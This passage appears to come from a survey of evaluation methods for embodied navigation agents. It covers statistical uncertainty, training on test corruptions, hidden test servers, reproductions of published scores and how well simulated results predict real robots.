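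Wu and colleagues evaluated CLOSER, the add-on that checks an object before the agent stops, with three seeds. The success rates had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, and the gains over the original agents ranged from 0.7 to 4.9 points. The smallest gain was on Gibson, from 88.6% to 89.3%, or seven more successes in 1,000 episodes. All three runs used the same episodes, so the standard deviations don't include the variation that a different choice of episodes would produce. CLOSER improved all 24 combinations of agent and dataset, which is better evidence for it than any of the small gains, although the combinations share episodes and are not 24 independent tests.

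Some tests have no evaluation noise. Singh's reruns reproduced every episode result exactly, but they don't show what a second training run would produce. In a larger experiment, one trained agent reached goals in its own room 39 points more often than goals in the other room (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). This p-value is evidence about that agent only, not the method used to train it. Another agent, trained after corrections to the data processing, had a difference of −6.4 points, which was not significant.

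He and colleagues say their intervals have the same limit: they describe the trained agents tested and do not replace repeated training. One of their two additions to DualVLN changed its success rate by −0.65 points (interval −2.56 to 1.31) and the other by +0.65 points (−1.52 to 2.83). Either result could change sign on other episodes, and nobody knows how much it would change with another training seed.

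Papers that do repeat the training often give a standard deviation, which is easy to confuse with a confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while the confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their average. It calculates the interval as the mean ± 1.96σ/√n for n training runs. With very few runs, 1.96 is too small. If three runs succeed in 55%, 57% and 62% of episodes, the formula gives 58% ± 4 points, but the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating σ from only three runs, gives ± 9 points.

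### Current guidance for robot policies

Most current advice comes from research on robot arms, but the same statistics apply to navigation. *RoboLab* (2026) ran 10 episodes per task and warns that a success rate near 50% on a single task is then uncertain by about ±30 points. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks or differences below 10 points. Even 100 episodes leave an uncertainty of about ±10 points on each score, so they may not be enough to confirm such a small difference.

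*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol used by a team at the Toyota Research Institute. The team runs 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The policies run in random order, and the operators don't know which one is running. The survey notes that the team chose these trial counts without deriving them. It also argues that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials. The equivalent for navigation is the number of unseen buildings.

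The Toyota team shows uncertainty as a curve instead of an interval, and *Memory Without Curation* (2026) does the same. If every success rate is equally plausible before the test, s successes in n trials give a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution for the true rate. Its width reflects the number of trials, not the variation between tasks, so a pooled score can have a narrow curve even if the robot always fails on one of the tasks.

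*Physical AI* recommends confidence intervals and cites earlier advice to use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of results before averaging. This keeps one unusual run from distorting an average over training runs, but it would be a poor way to average over corruptions. For L3MVN's four depth results, it would drop the collapse to 0.04 along with the 1.02 and give 0.59.

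A benchmark with many corruptions also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If 22 corruptions had no effect, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about one on average. *OpenFlyV2* (2026), a study of drone navigation, uses the Holm method when it compares several models. This method compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold.

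Chen and colleagues recommend reporting clean and disturbed success under the same protocol, then retention with its clean denominator, then the results for each disturbance and severity. Authors could also release one line per episode, listing the building, the corruption, its severity, both kinds of seed and the result. Readers could then change most of the other choices in this section themselves. They could calculate the drop, the worst case or a building-level interval, and choose weights that match the faults their own robot is likely to meet.

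## Training on the disturbances used in the test

An agent may cope with a blurred camera because it can navigate with poor images in general, or because it trained on thousands of blurred images. A corruption is unseen if it is new to both the agent and any program that cleans up its images, and seen otherwise. Robustness to unseen corruptions is better evidence of how an agent will handle untested faults, but both kinds of robustness can produce the same score.

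A fixed public suite blurs the distinction over time. Its corruptions are new to every existing agent when it first appears, but after that anyone can download the code and read which ones do the most damage. Researchers can then train on those corruptions, train on similar ones, or keep whichever design happens to score best. Scores rise in all three cases, even if the agents are no better at handling other faults.

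### RobustNav's rule and its calibration budget

Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected others to add corruptions to their training data, so they recommended that agents in future comparisons not be trained on the corruptions used in the test. They did allow an agent to take about 166,000 steps in the corrupted apartments to calibrate itself, as a newly delivered robot might, but without rewards or any other information about the task. This calibration budget equals about 550 episodes of the maximum length, or 0.2% of the agent's original training.

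The budget is based on how long an agent needed to recover reasonably under the worst corruptions with full supervision. An unsupervised method may learn more slowly, so failing within the budget doesn't show that it would still fail with more practice.

The table gives success rates for the PointNav camera agent with several remedies. Augmentation means random crops, shifts and colour changes during training. In action prediction, the agent also learns to predict which action was taken between two images. In rotation prediction, it also learns to predict how far an image has been turned. The adapted versions then train only on this side task in the test apartments, while the supervised version trains on navigation there.

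| Remedy | Clean | Narrow view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.82 | 42.49 | 75.89 | 82.07 | 33.58 |
| Augmentation | 98.45 | 71.70 | 81.26 | 88.44 | 23.93 |
| Action prediction | 98.45 | 45.68 | 83.35 | 72.70 | 20.38 |
| Action prediction, adapted | 37.31 | 32.94 | 40.95 | 57.87 | 14.19 |
| Rotation prediction | 98.73 | 44.95 | 32.21 | 67.06 | 23.48 |
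| Rotation prediction, adapted | 94.63 | 50.59 | 79.16 | 60.42 | 61.06 |
| Supervised practice | not tested | 72.88 | 97.18 | 96.54 | 91.81 |

No unsupervised remedy helps under every disturbance. Augmentation adds 29 points with a narrow view but loses 10 under spatter. Under defocus blur, adaptation with rotation prediction gains 3 points over the agent that had no remedy. It gains 47 points over the agent that had rotation training without adaptation, but most of that makes up for points lost to the rotation training.

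Supervised practice recovers most of the loss, except with the narrow view. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this practice an "anecdotal upper bound." Because the agent practices in the test apartments, its 91.81% under spatter reflects familiarity with the rooms as well as with the corruption.

### Training on similar disturbances

Augmentation helps most with the narrow view, probably because a random crop resembles one. The augmented agent's success rate is only one point below that of the agent with supervised practice, although its SPL is 7 points lower. The augmented agent followed the rule, but random crops had already exposed it to something close to the narrow view.

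Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) took this approach further in *Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation*. They collected 60,000 images from RoboTHOR's training apartments, added Gaussian noise, hid three quarters of each image and trained a network to reconstruct the clean originals. They then used the first half of the network, without further training, as the vision system of a PointNav agent. Gaussian noise isn't one of RobustNav's corruptions, so this method also complies with the rule.

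| Agent | Clean | Spatter | Speckle noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Cracked lens | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNav's camera agent | 98.82 | 33.58 | 67.42 | 75.89 | 95.72 | 82.07 | 42.49 |
| Peng and colleagues, no noise in training | 92.36 | 8.55 | 10.10 | 67.42 | 79.34 | 48.95 | 31.57 |
| Peng and colleagues, noise in training | 94.09 | 89.26 | 81.26 | 92.81 | 93.45 | 83.08 | 54.41 |

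The noise training adds 81 points under spatter and 71 under speckle noise, compared with 14 to 34 under the other disturbances. Peng and colleagues suggest that spatter and speckle noise benefit most because they are close to Gaussian noise. But the training also helped against blur, a cracked lens and a narrow view, which don't resemble Gaussian noise, so the agent gained some general robustness. The noise training doesn't explain the lower clean score, since the version trained without noise scored even lower.

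A rule that forbids training on listed corruptions can't exclude everything that resembles them. Researchers can address this by naming the disturbances they used in training and reporting results separately for the test corruptions least like those disturbances.

### NavTrust's four strategies

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained on the kinds of corruption they tested. They applied three strategies to ETPNav's camera and depth images, using a subset of R2R:

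- Data augmentation adds corrupted images to the training data. It can draw a new corruption for every frame or keep one for a whole episode.
- Distillation trains a student agent on corrupted images to imitate a teacher that has already had augmented training.
- Adapters are small extra layers that learn to correct the image features while the rest of the network stays fixed.

The table gives the average retention for camera and depth corruptions, then the success rate under each depth corruption. The weighted version of augmentation more often sampled the corruptions that had caused the worst results. The stronger version raised the training severity from 0.6 to 0.9 for camera corruptions and to 0.8 for depth corruptions.

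| Strategy | Camera, mean | Depth, mean | Gaussian noise | Missing data | Multipath | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, per frame | 0.89 | 0.67 | 33 | 51 | 31 | 59 |
| Augmentation, per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 | 59 | 25 | 43 | 61 |
| Per episode, weighted | 0.93 | 0.73 | 38 | 32 | 56 | 63 |
| Per episode, stronger | 0.94 | 0.75 | 42 | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 42 | 66 | 61 | 52 |
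| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 | 55 | 54 | 62 | 60 |

Training on a corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to it. Per-episode augmentation gives a retention of 0.92 on camera corruptions, but the agent succeeds in only 25% of episodes with missing depth data. Jiang and colleagues prefer it to the per-frame version because a constant fault lets ETPNav update its map consistently. This explanation fits the average results, but the per-frame version succeeds twice as often when depth data is missing. Adapters raise retention on depth corruptions from 0.62 to 0.89 but ruin the agent's use of the camera. Jiang and colleagues attribute this damage to an incompatible image network.

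In the fourth strategy, a language model rewrites each instruction before the episode starts. A small model fine-tuned to produce instructions in the style of RxR raised average retention under corrupted instructions by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. Some of the smaller model's advantage may come from matching the benchmark's style.

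These results show how much an agent can gain when its designers know which faults to expect. To test how an agent handles unexpected faults, an experimenter could train it on all the corruptions but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each corruption. Similar corruptions, such as the two kinds of blur, would have to be left out of training together.

### The clean score behind the retention figures

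NavTrust doesn't report the retrained agents' clean success rates, and Jiang and colleagues almost certainly calculated these agents' ratios of corrupted to clean success using the original ETPNav's clean success rate of 65%. Under camera corruptions, the agent with per-episode augmentation succeeds in 59.6% of episodes on average and has a ratio of 0.92, which implies a denominator of 64.8. Under depth corruptions, its 47% success rate and ratio of 0.72 imply 65.3. All twelve averages in the table fit a denominator of 65 after allowing for rounding, and six retrained agents are unlikely to have all kept exactly that clean success rate.

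This would hide any effect of retraining on clean performance. If per-episode augmentation lowered the clean success rate by 5 points, to 60%, the agent would keep 99% of its own clean score under camera corruptions, but the table would still show 0.92. If the clean rate instead rose to 70%, the agent would keep only 85% of it, and the table would again show 0.92.

Dividing each agent's score under disturbance by its own clean score can be just as misleading. In RobustNav, the agent adapted with action prediction succeeded in 57.87% of episodes with a cracked lens but only 37.31% in clean conditions, so its retention was 155%. Dividing by the original agent's clean score instead gives 59%. Reporting clean scores before and after retraining avoids both problems.

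### Tests on unseen corruptions since 2024

*Seeing Through Uncertainty* (Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes FEP-Nav, a PointNav agent that adapts during the episode. Its vision network normally rescales image features using averages from training. FEP-Nav recalculates these averages from the current image. A second network, trained only on clean images, then turns the features back into a picture, which the agent uses to navigate.

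In tests under eight corruptions, on 994 episodes in 14 Gibson buildings, FEP-Nav succeeded in an average of 92% of the corrupted episodes. The same agent without adaptation succeeded in 70%, and DUA, an existing method that only updates the averages, in 88%. Unlike RobustNav's adapted agents, FEP-Nav needs no practice period. Three of the other methods in the test had to be reset before every episode, because their changes otherwise built up until the agent stopped working.

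The same study includes MPRNet, an image-restoration network that trained on pairs of clean and corrupted pictures.

| Corruption | No adaptation | MPRNet | FEP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75 | 92 | 83 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 96 | 86 |
| Speckle noise | 67 | 89 | 94 |
| Rain | 23 | 24 | 89 |

MPRNet does better on blur but does not help in rain. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that the simulated corruptions may look like MPRNet's training images to a person but differ from them statistically. Training on a corruption of the same name therefore does not guarantee that a model will handle the version used in the test.

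In VLN, Zhang and Chen trained their image-restoration program, FlowDec, on generic image alterations instead of the test corruptions. It raised NaVid's average success rate under the six corruptions in their main comparison from about 21.6% to 27.0% on R2R-CE, and from about 30.7% to 33.6% on RxR-CE. Without corruptions, FlowDec lowered NaVid's success rate only slightly, from 41.40% to 40.89% on R2R-CE and from 45.65% to 45.41% on RxR-CE. Even with FlowDec, the corruptions reduced NaVid's success rate on R2R-CE by about a third. FlowDec's gains are much smaller than those from training on the test corruptions in RobustNav, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

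*SpikingNav* changes the network rather than the training data. Its artificial neurons pass on a signal only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold, so small disturbances may have no effect. Average ObjectNav success under RobustNav's seven visual corruptions rose from 8.45% to 13.71%. The paper describes its baseline as a reimplementation, but the baseline's ObjectNav results match the published RobustNav results to two decimal places. If the baseline results were taken from the RobustNav paper, differences in training may account for part of the gain.

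Another approach, used in *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), is to update a VLN agent with human feedback during testing. The method tries to choose the routes and steps where feedback is most useful. RobustNav's calibration budget excludes such feedback, so a fair comparison with unsupervised methods would have to count the requests for it.

### Choosing settings on the reported episodes

Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training, by their test scores can also inflate the reported result, even if the agent never trains on the test episodes. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50%, and the errors in their measured rates are independent. The highest measured rate will average about 58% on 100 episodes and about 52% on the 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE. Real checkpoints tend to succeed and fail in the same episodes, which makes the bias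 smaller, but the bias still favours the team that tries the most versions.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score under a corruption can select for real robustness to that corruption, as well as exploit chance. If two checkpoints are equal in clean conditions but one performs better under spatter, choosing by the spatter score produces an agent that is more robust to spatter in particular. The corruption then influences development even if it is not in the training data.

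Zhang and Chen compared settings for two of FlowDec's thresholds under shot noise and fog, two of the six corruptions in their main results. If they used the same episodes, the scores for those two corruptions are slightly too favourable. Jiang and colleagues weighted their augmentation by earlier evaluation results. If those results came from the test episodes, their scores may also be too favourable. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* tries a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter needs no training, but someone who already knows that the test contains speckle noise would naturally choose it.

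Selection rarely explains large differences. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested two versions of FEP-Nav on the same episodes, and the better one led by an average of 8 points across the eight corruptions. Picking the luckier of two equally good agents would produce a much smaller lead. Selection could, however, explain a lead of one or two points.

Reporting results on public validation episodes is standard in VLN, and most of the VLN studies described above do it, including Wang and colleagues' study of StereoNav. These episodes are usually called "unseen" because the agent hasn't trained in those buildings, but the researchers may have seen its scores there hundreds of times. RobustNav's results under corruption also come from public validation scenes, in this case 15 apartments, so its cracked-lens test contains at most 15 crack patterns.

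### Hidden test servers

A hidden test server prevents much of this. In the 2020 Habitat contest, teams received the training and validation buildings but not the test buildings. Each team uploaded its agent in a software container, and the organisers' server ran it and returned the scores. Teams therefore couldn't train in the test buildings, study individual failures there or change simulator settings such as sliding.

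The contest had three phases. A small practice set, with up to 30 submissions a day, let teams check that the server reproduced their own results. A second set supplied the public leaderboard and the scores for papers, with up to 10 submissions a day. A third set decided the winners. Each team had five attempts at it, and the organisers kept the results secret until the final announcement.

The leaderboard was open from March 2 to May 31, so one team could have collected about 900 scores on the second set, enough to tune an agent to hidden episodes. The rules included the warning "Don't overfit to the test set." The third set's limit of five attempts was a much stronger protection.

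In Google's RxR-Habitat competition, held from 2021 to 2023, teams ran their agents themselves and submitted the resulting paths, which the server compared with the true ones. This kept the answers secret, but the server couldn't check how a team had produced its paths.

*Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (Yadav, 2023) reports that submissions to Habitat's ObjectNav contest rose from 400 in 2021 to 1,022 in 2022. The 2023 edition, which used the same three phases, appears to be the latest, since AI Habitat's code repository for the contest, *habitat challenge* (2023), presents it as current and archives the earlier ones. It is unclear whether the server still accepts entries.

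Even in 2020, the organisers hid the test buildings but not the disturbances. The rules named the source of the motion noise, so teams could train with the same noise. The organisers could have added unannounced corruptions, because the agents ran on their server. Organisers can't do this when the server only receives finished paths, as it does for RxR-Habitat.

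## Rerunning published results

Researchers can check a published score by running the released agent with the released code, running it in a shared harness (a program that runs the same tests on many agents), or training the agent again from the paper's description. All three are called reproduction, but a failure means something different in each.

| Test | What comes from the original authors | What a failure can mean |
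|---|---|---|
| Released agent, released code | the trained network and the test program | the release differs from what the authors ran, or outside software has changed since |
| Released agent, shared harness | the trained network | the two programs differ in protocol, the harness feeds the agent the wrong inputs, or the published score is wrong |
| Retraining | the written description | the description is incomplete, the new code has a mistake, training varies between seeds, or the method doesn't work |

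Only retraining tests the method itself, and even then a failure to reproduce the result has three possible explanations that don't discredit the method. A successful rerun of the released code is also weak evidence, because it uses all the original's hidden settings, such as whether the agent slides along obstacles when it hits them.

### Six ObjectNav systems with their own code

Lee and colleagues reran six published ObjectNav systems under the ordinary rules before adding their real-time clock. They believe this is the largest reproducibility study of systems that search for objects without navigation training. The table gives success rates on the two versions of HM3D, with a dash where they list no published score.

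| System | v1, published | v1, rerun | v2, published | v2, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefMapNav | 61.4 | 65.5 | – | 73.5 |
| TriHelper | 56.5 | 52.7 | – | 64.0 |
| OpenFMNav | 54.9 | 46.3 | – | 57.5 |
| GAMap | 53.1 | 48.8 | – | 61.3 |
| VLFM | 52.5 | 52.6 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| L3MVN | 50.4 | 47.9 | 36.3 | 58.9 |

VLFM's results reproduce almost exactly. OpenFMNav drops from third place to last on v1, but it relied on two preview versions of GPT-4 that are now deprecated. Lee and colleagues substituted newer OpenAI models, which they consider at least as strong. Because no one can rerun the original test, the drop doesn't show that the original score was wrong.

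L3MVN's paper describes one language model, but its code loads another, and TriHelper's paper and code differ on some settings. Lee and colleagues followed the paper in both cases. They also ran BeliefMapNav in Habitat 0.2.4 instead of 0.2.5, so that all six systems used the same simulator version, and fixed faults that would have halted it. BeliefMapNav's score rose by 4 points, and any of these changes could be the cause.

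The largest gap between published and rerun scores is 22.6 points, for L3MVN on v2. The published figure is probably the wrong one, though Lee and colleagues don't explain the gap. In their reruns, every system scores 8 to 13 points higher on v2, which has no stairs, than on v1, but L3MVN's published score is 14 points lower on v2. A new agent with 55% on v2 would score 19 points above L3MVN's published result and 4 points below its rerun.

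### Three VLN agents in one harness

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, tested released agents in a harness built at XPENG Robotics. The three VLN agents ran the same R2R-CE episodes with a single forward camera and a 500-step limit. Only the code for preparing each agent's images and decoding its actions differed.

| Agent | SR, published | SR, rerun | SPL, published | SPL, rerun | Oracle success, published | Oracle success, rerun |
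|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusVLN | 60.50 | 57.26 | 56.80 | 52.99 | 65.20 | 62.91 |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 58.60 | 57.31 | 49.60 | 48.01 | 71.60 | 69.55 |
| StreamVLN | 56.40 | 55.85 | 50.20 | 49.97 | 63.60 | 63.13 |

JanusVLN's published lead over RynnBrain-Nav in success rate was 1.9 points, or about 35 of the 1,839 episodes. In the rerun, RynnBrain-Nav is ahead by one episode. JanusVLN still leads in SPL, but its lead shrinks from 7.2 to 5.0 points. RynnBrain-Nav comes near the goal more often but also fails to stop there more often, while JanusVLN takes more direct routes when it succeeds.

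Li and colleagues describe their results as close to the published ones. That is fair for the scores, which agree even more closely on RxR-CE, where no success rate, SPL or nDTW differs by more than 1.27 points. But the agreement is not close enough to support a ranking when the top agents are two points apart.

The remaining gaps have several possible explanations. The original papers give only averages, without results for each episode or matching random seeds, so nobody can identify which episodes changed. Software versions differ, and the code for preparing images, decoding actions, handling collisions and stopping may differ too. A small difference early in an episode changes the next image, and the error can then grow.

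With sliding on, He and colleagues measured 58.02% for JanusVLN, so two separate reruns now fall 2.5 to 3.2 points short of the published figure. Three reruns of StreamVLN gave between 55.85% and 57.10%, on either side of the published 56.40%. The discrepancy therefore seems specific to JanusVLN's published result or its release. Confusing the agent's two versions would not explain it, because *JanusVLN* (2025) reports 60.5% for the version trained with extra data and 52.8% for the one without, and the reruns match neither.

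Reruns can also agree on an unrealistic score. Blocking cut JanusVLN's success rate by more than half, so Li and colleagues almost certainly had sliding on too. Their rerun would then include the same benefit from sliding.

### When the harness is wrong

A low score in a new harness is, first of all, a reason to suspect the harness. The best evidence comes from robot arms. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, ran six published control programs in a shared harness. Most of the published scores came out within a few points, but only after a hunt for undocumented settings:

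- One program, X-VLA, fell from 97.8% to 42% when the harness read the arm's own position from the wrong source.
- A program that outputs absolute positions scored 0% if the harness took them for changes in position, because the positions added up and the arm went off course. Both are lists of seven numbers, so nothing in the data reveals the mix-up.
- OpenVLA crops its images during testing, which its paper doesn't mention. Leaving out the crop cost about 3 points.

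The small error is arguably the most dangerous of the three. Anyone would investigate a score of 0%, but a loss of 3 points, which is about what JanusVLN lost, looks like an ordinary rerun result.

Sometimes the reason a rerun falls short of the published results remains unknown. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports several weeks of trying to reproduce another team's scores from its released weights, with that team's advice. Nearly all the scores stayed well below the published ones. The paper lists three possible reasons: chance, since each task had only 200 episodes; a different checkpoint from the one in the original paper; or a mistake in the new test code. The wrong checkpoint is a real possibility, since Li and colleagues had to leave out one robot-arm program whose released weights were confirmed to be incorrect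 and had no replacement.

### Scores under corruption

Robustness scores may be harder to reproduce than scores on undisturbed tasks. Li and colleagues reran five robot-arm programs on LIBERO, a set of undisturbed tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs those tasks in seven ways. The five LIBERO averages differed from the published values by at most 1.8 points. Eight of the 35 scores under disturbance differed by more than 5 points.

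In the worst case, a program called π0 had a published success rate of 79.0% under sensor noise but scored 18.7% in the rerun. Dividing by its clean LIBERO average gives a retention of 84% from the published figures and 20% from the rerun. Other evaluations of the public weights also found 16% to 20%, and the benchmark's maintainers are investigating the original figure. The change in this one entry lowered π0's average over all the disturbances from 53.6% to 46.8%.

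A disturbed test has more parts that can differ, including the noise program, its severity and the point at which it alters the image. Li and colleagues ran the navigation agents only on clean episodes, so their study can't show whether navigation has the same problem.

### The TwoRoom reproduction

Singh ran a harness test on LeWorldModel and also retrained it. LeWorldModel learns a world model, which is a network that predicts how its view will change after an action. A planner tries sequences of actions inside this model and executes the one that is predicted to end nearest the goal. In TwoRoom, the simplest of its tests, a dot moves through two rooms joined by a door. The original paper reports that LeWorldModel reaches about 87% of goals in this test, while comparable methods reach 97% to 100%.

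Singh first ran the original authors' weights. Each test episode starts from the first frame of a recorded run and takes a later position in that run as the goal. The paper's appendix sets the goal 100 frames ahead and allows 150 steps, but the released configuration file sets it 25 frames ahead and allows 50 steps.

| Goal | Step limit | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Position 25 frames later (configuration) | 50 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
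| Position 100 frames later | 50 | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Position 100 frames later (appendix) | 150 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| The target of the recorded run | 150 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Three other readings of the appendix gave 10% to 14%. Only the configuration's values reproduce the published figure; with fifty episodes, 84% is compatible with 87%. Singh does not know which values the original authors used. They had not answered a letter of 31 July 2026 by the time the reproduction appeared in August.

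The first and last rows use the same fifty episodes, weights and planner, but the test constructs the goal differently. In 39 episodes the dot reached the goal only in the first version, and in one episode it did so only in the last. The last version also allows three times as many steps, which works in its favour. Distance probably explains much of the difference. The dot starts an average of 46 units from the goal in the first version and about 136 in the last, in an arena roughly 192 units across.

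The appendix's version of the test needs a goal 100 frames ahead, but no recorded run is longer than 101 frames, so only the 6,056 full-length runs can supply one. In those runs, the program that collected the data ran out of time, and it had reached its own target in just 91 of them. The agent's goal is therefore usually the place where the program ended up after failing to reach its target. Singh found this with a one-minute check of the run lengths, after spending a day ruling out five other explanations. Related documentation treats the distance as a maximum, which would make all 10,000 runs eligible, but Singh did not test that reading.

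For the retraining, Singh wrote new code from the paper and the release. The first version did not learn properly, because four conventions appear in the original program but in none of its configuration files:

1. The model sees every fifth frame and receives all five actions in between. Singh's first version passed on only one of them, which left a typical error of 25.6 units in the implied movement, about twice the movement itself.
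2. The program sets the width of the network's action input to ten, which is five actions of two numbers each.
3. The program rescales pixel colours with the averages of the ImageNet photographs. Without this step, the released weights predict the next view five times worse than a guess that nothing moves.
4. The program also rescales the actions by their average and spread, after it drops missing values. Every recorded run ends with one.

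With all four corrections in place, the prediction error on unseen data fell by a factor of 36. The retrained agent reached 94% of the nearer goals, more than the agent with the original weights, though over fifty episodes the difference could be due to chance. The next table adds an earlier agent that Singh trained without the corrections.

| Agent | 25 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
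|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before the corrections | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| Original weights | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| Singh's, corrected | 94 | 20 | 26 |
| Random actions | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The uncorrected agent is the worst of the three trained agents on near goals and by far the best on distant ones, so the undocumented choice of protocol affects the ranking as well as the score. It is unclear why the better predictors fail at long range. They tend to overshoot, but they also look at three past frames instead of one, and Singh could not separate the two factors.

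Singh is unusually frank about false alarms. One early run of the original weights scored 46% because the harness scaled the actions wrongly, although every automatic check had passed. For three training runs, Singh measured success in a simplified copy of TwoRoom that looked right to a person but did not match the original closely enough for the network, so those results were invalid. A less persistent researcher could have published either set of results as a failed reproduction.

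The study uses TwoRoom, a toy world without cameras, furniture or the kind of collisions a robot meets, and each test has only fifty episodes. Singh trained with one seed and for ten passes through the data, as the appendix states, rather than the hundred in the configuration. Singh also never ran the original training program, so the study shows that the configuration files don't describe a working system, but not whether the original training works. It is unknown how often navigation papers have similar gaps, but none of these four conventions is specific to toy worlds.

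### Policies compared with the other parts held fixed

Researchers can reproduce a score exactly and still credit it to the wrong part of the system. The 2025 ObjectNav study by Wang and colleagues, accepted for ECCV 2026, examined this problem on Gibson. In the systems they studied, an object detector labels the camera image, the labels are added to a map, and a policy picks where to explore next. Researchers usually present the policy as their contribution.

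Wang and colleagues kept the detector and map fixed and trained five policies, changing one design choice at a time. Success rates ranged only from 83.4% to 85.2%. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer changed the rate by 0.1 percentage points, and shrinking the map from 20 layers to 3 changed it by 0.4. With about 1,000 episodes, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

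SPL varied more, from 43.3 for a policy that picks one of four corners of the map to 48.2 for one that can pick any point. But this comparison was not fully controlled. The study's table of heuristics, the hand-written rules that run alongside a policy, shows that of the two, only the any-point policy had a rule that stops the agent from abandoning a goal too early. With that rule, the corner policy reaches an SPL of 47.5, which removes most of the gap.

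The other parts of the system mattered more. With a simple rule that picks corners at random, the success rate ranged from 76.0% to 83.8% depending on the detector. A helper that turns the robot when it gets stuck added 3.1 points to the any-point policy's success rate. Many systems contain such helpers, but papers rarely describe them. With the best detector, the random-corner rule scored only 0.6 points below the trained any-point policy and higher than all ten earlier results in the study's comparison, which range from 65.7% to 82.6%.

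That range includes two results for one method, SemExp, which has 65.7% in its own paper and 71.7% in a later paper, PONI. PONI also introduced a detector tuned to Gibson, which may explain the 6-point difference, since the same detector added 6.1 points to the random-corner rule.

When a robustness test blurs the camera, a difference in score between two complete systems may come mostly from their detectors. To attribute the difference to the policies, a paper would have to test both with the same detector and the same helpers. The study reports only one score per policy, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with a second training run.

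### A minimum release

Each of these failures points to something that the original authors could have published. Five items would cover most of them.

A seed is not enough to recreate a benchmark's episode list. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a fault in LeRobot, a robot-learning library, that makes the sequence of starting states depend on when the agent ends its episodes, so two agents with the same seed can face different tests. The list alone is not enough to reproduce a result either. *C²Nav* (2026) uses a public file of 100 R2R-CE episodes that earlier papers share, but warns that controllers and model settings still differ between those papers.

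Singh's four conventions were in the code but in no configuration file, and Habitat's sliding default is just as easy to miss. The test program should write out every setting it used after combining all files and defaults, including how it constructs goals and prepares images and actions.

A published result should include the versions of the simulator, the libraries and the trained weights. Savva and colleagues provided some of this information in 2019, when they named the exact revisions of Habitat's code and printed the training command. For simulators that compute physics on a graphics card, the record should also include the number of parallel copies. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that copies running side by side in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave different outcomes even with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness.

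Rerunning a published result requires the corruption code and its seeds, because a name and a severity number don't specify a disturbance. This can have large consequences, as the dispute over π0's sensor noise shows. The code should include the step that feeds the altered image to the agent, since shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise.

With the result of every episode, Li and colleagues could have looked up the episodes that JanusVLN lost. If the results include each path and stopping point, others can also rescore old runs under a corrected success rule, like the one in STOPWATCH, without running the agent again.

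Saving all of this takes little space or effort. For R2R-CE with one clean run and twelve corruptions, the results come to 23,907 lines, a small file even with the stopping points included. Choi and colleagues' harness already saves its version, the configuration and the episode results after every run.

Authors could also publish the exact actions for a few dozen episodes, so that others could repeat Lee and colleagues' action-by-action check. On their 30 episodes, the actions matched for every system except BeliefMapNav, whose GPU computations made an exact match difficult.

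Agents that depend on a company's online model remain a problem because the model can become unavailable, as OpenFMNav's did. Their authors could save the model's replies for each episode so that others could replay the published run and check its score, but others still couldn't test the agent on a new building or a new corruption.

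## Whether simulated results predict real robots

Kadian and colleagues distinguished between how realistic a simulator's images and movements are and how well it predicts the order in which agents would rank on a real robot. They argued that researchers should judge simulators mainly by how well they predict. Crude graphics do little harm to the ranking if they lower every agent's performance by about the same amount, but a simulator with excellent graphics can still rank agents wrongly if one unrealistic rule, such as letting robots slide along walls, favours some of them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, adds that a simulator can produce agents that work well on real robots and still be a poor guide for choosing between them.

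### A laboratory scanned into Habitat

Kadian and colleagues arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 m room to make an easy, a medium and a hard layout. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine PointNav agents then ran the same 15 routes three times in simulation and three times on a LoCoBot, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

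All nine agents had the same type of network but differed in their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings used for training. The real robot found its position with a laser scanner, which was off by about 7 cm on average, compared with 40 cm for its wheel and inertial sensors, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of position errors.

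To compare the two worlds, Kadian and colleagues introduced the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated scores sᵢ and their real scores rᵢ:

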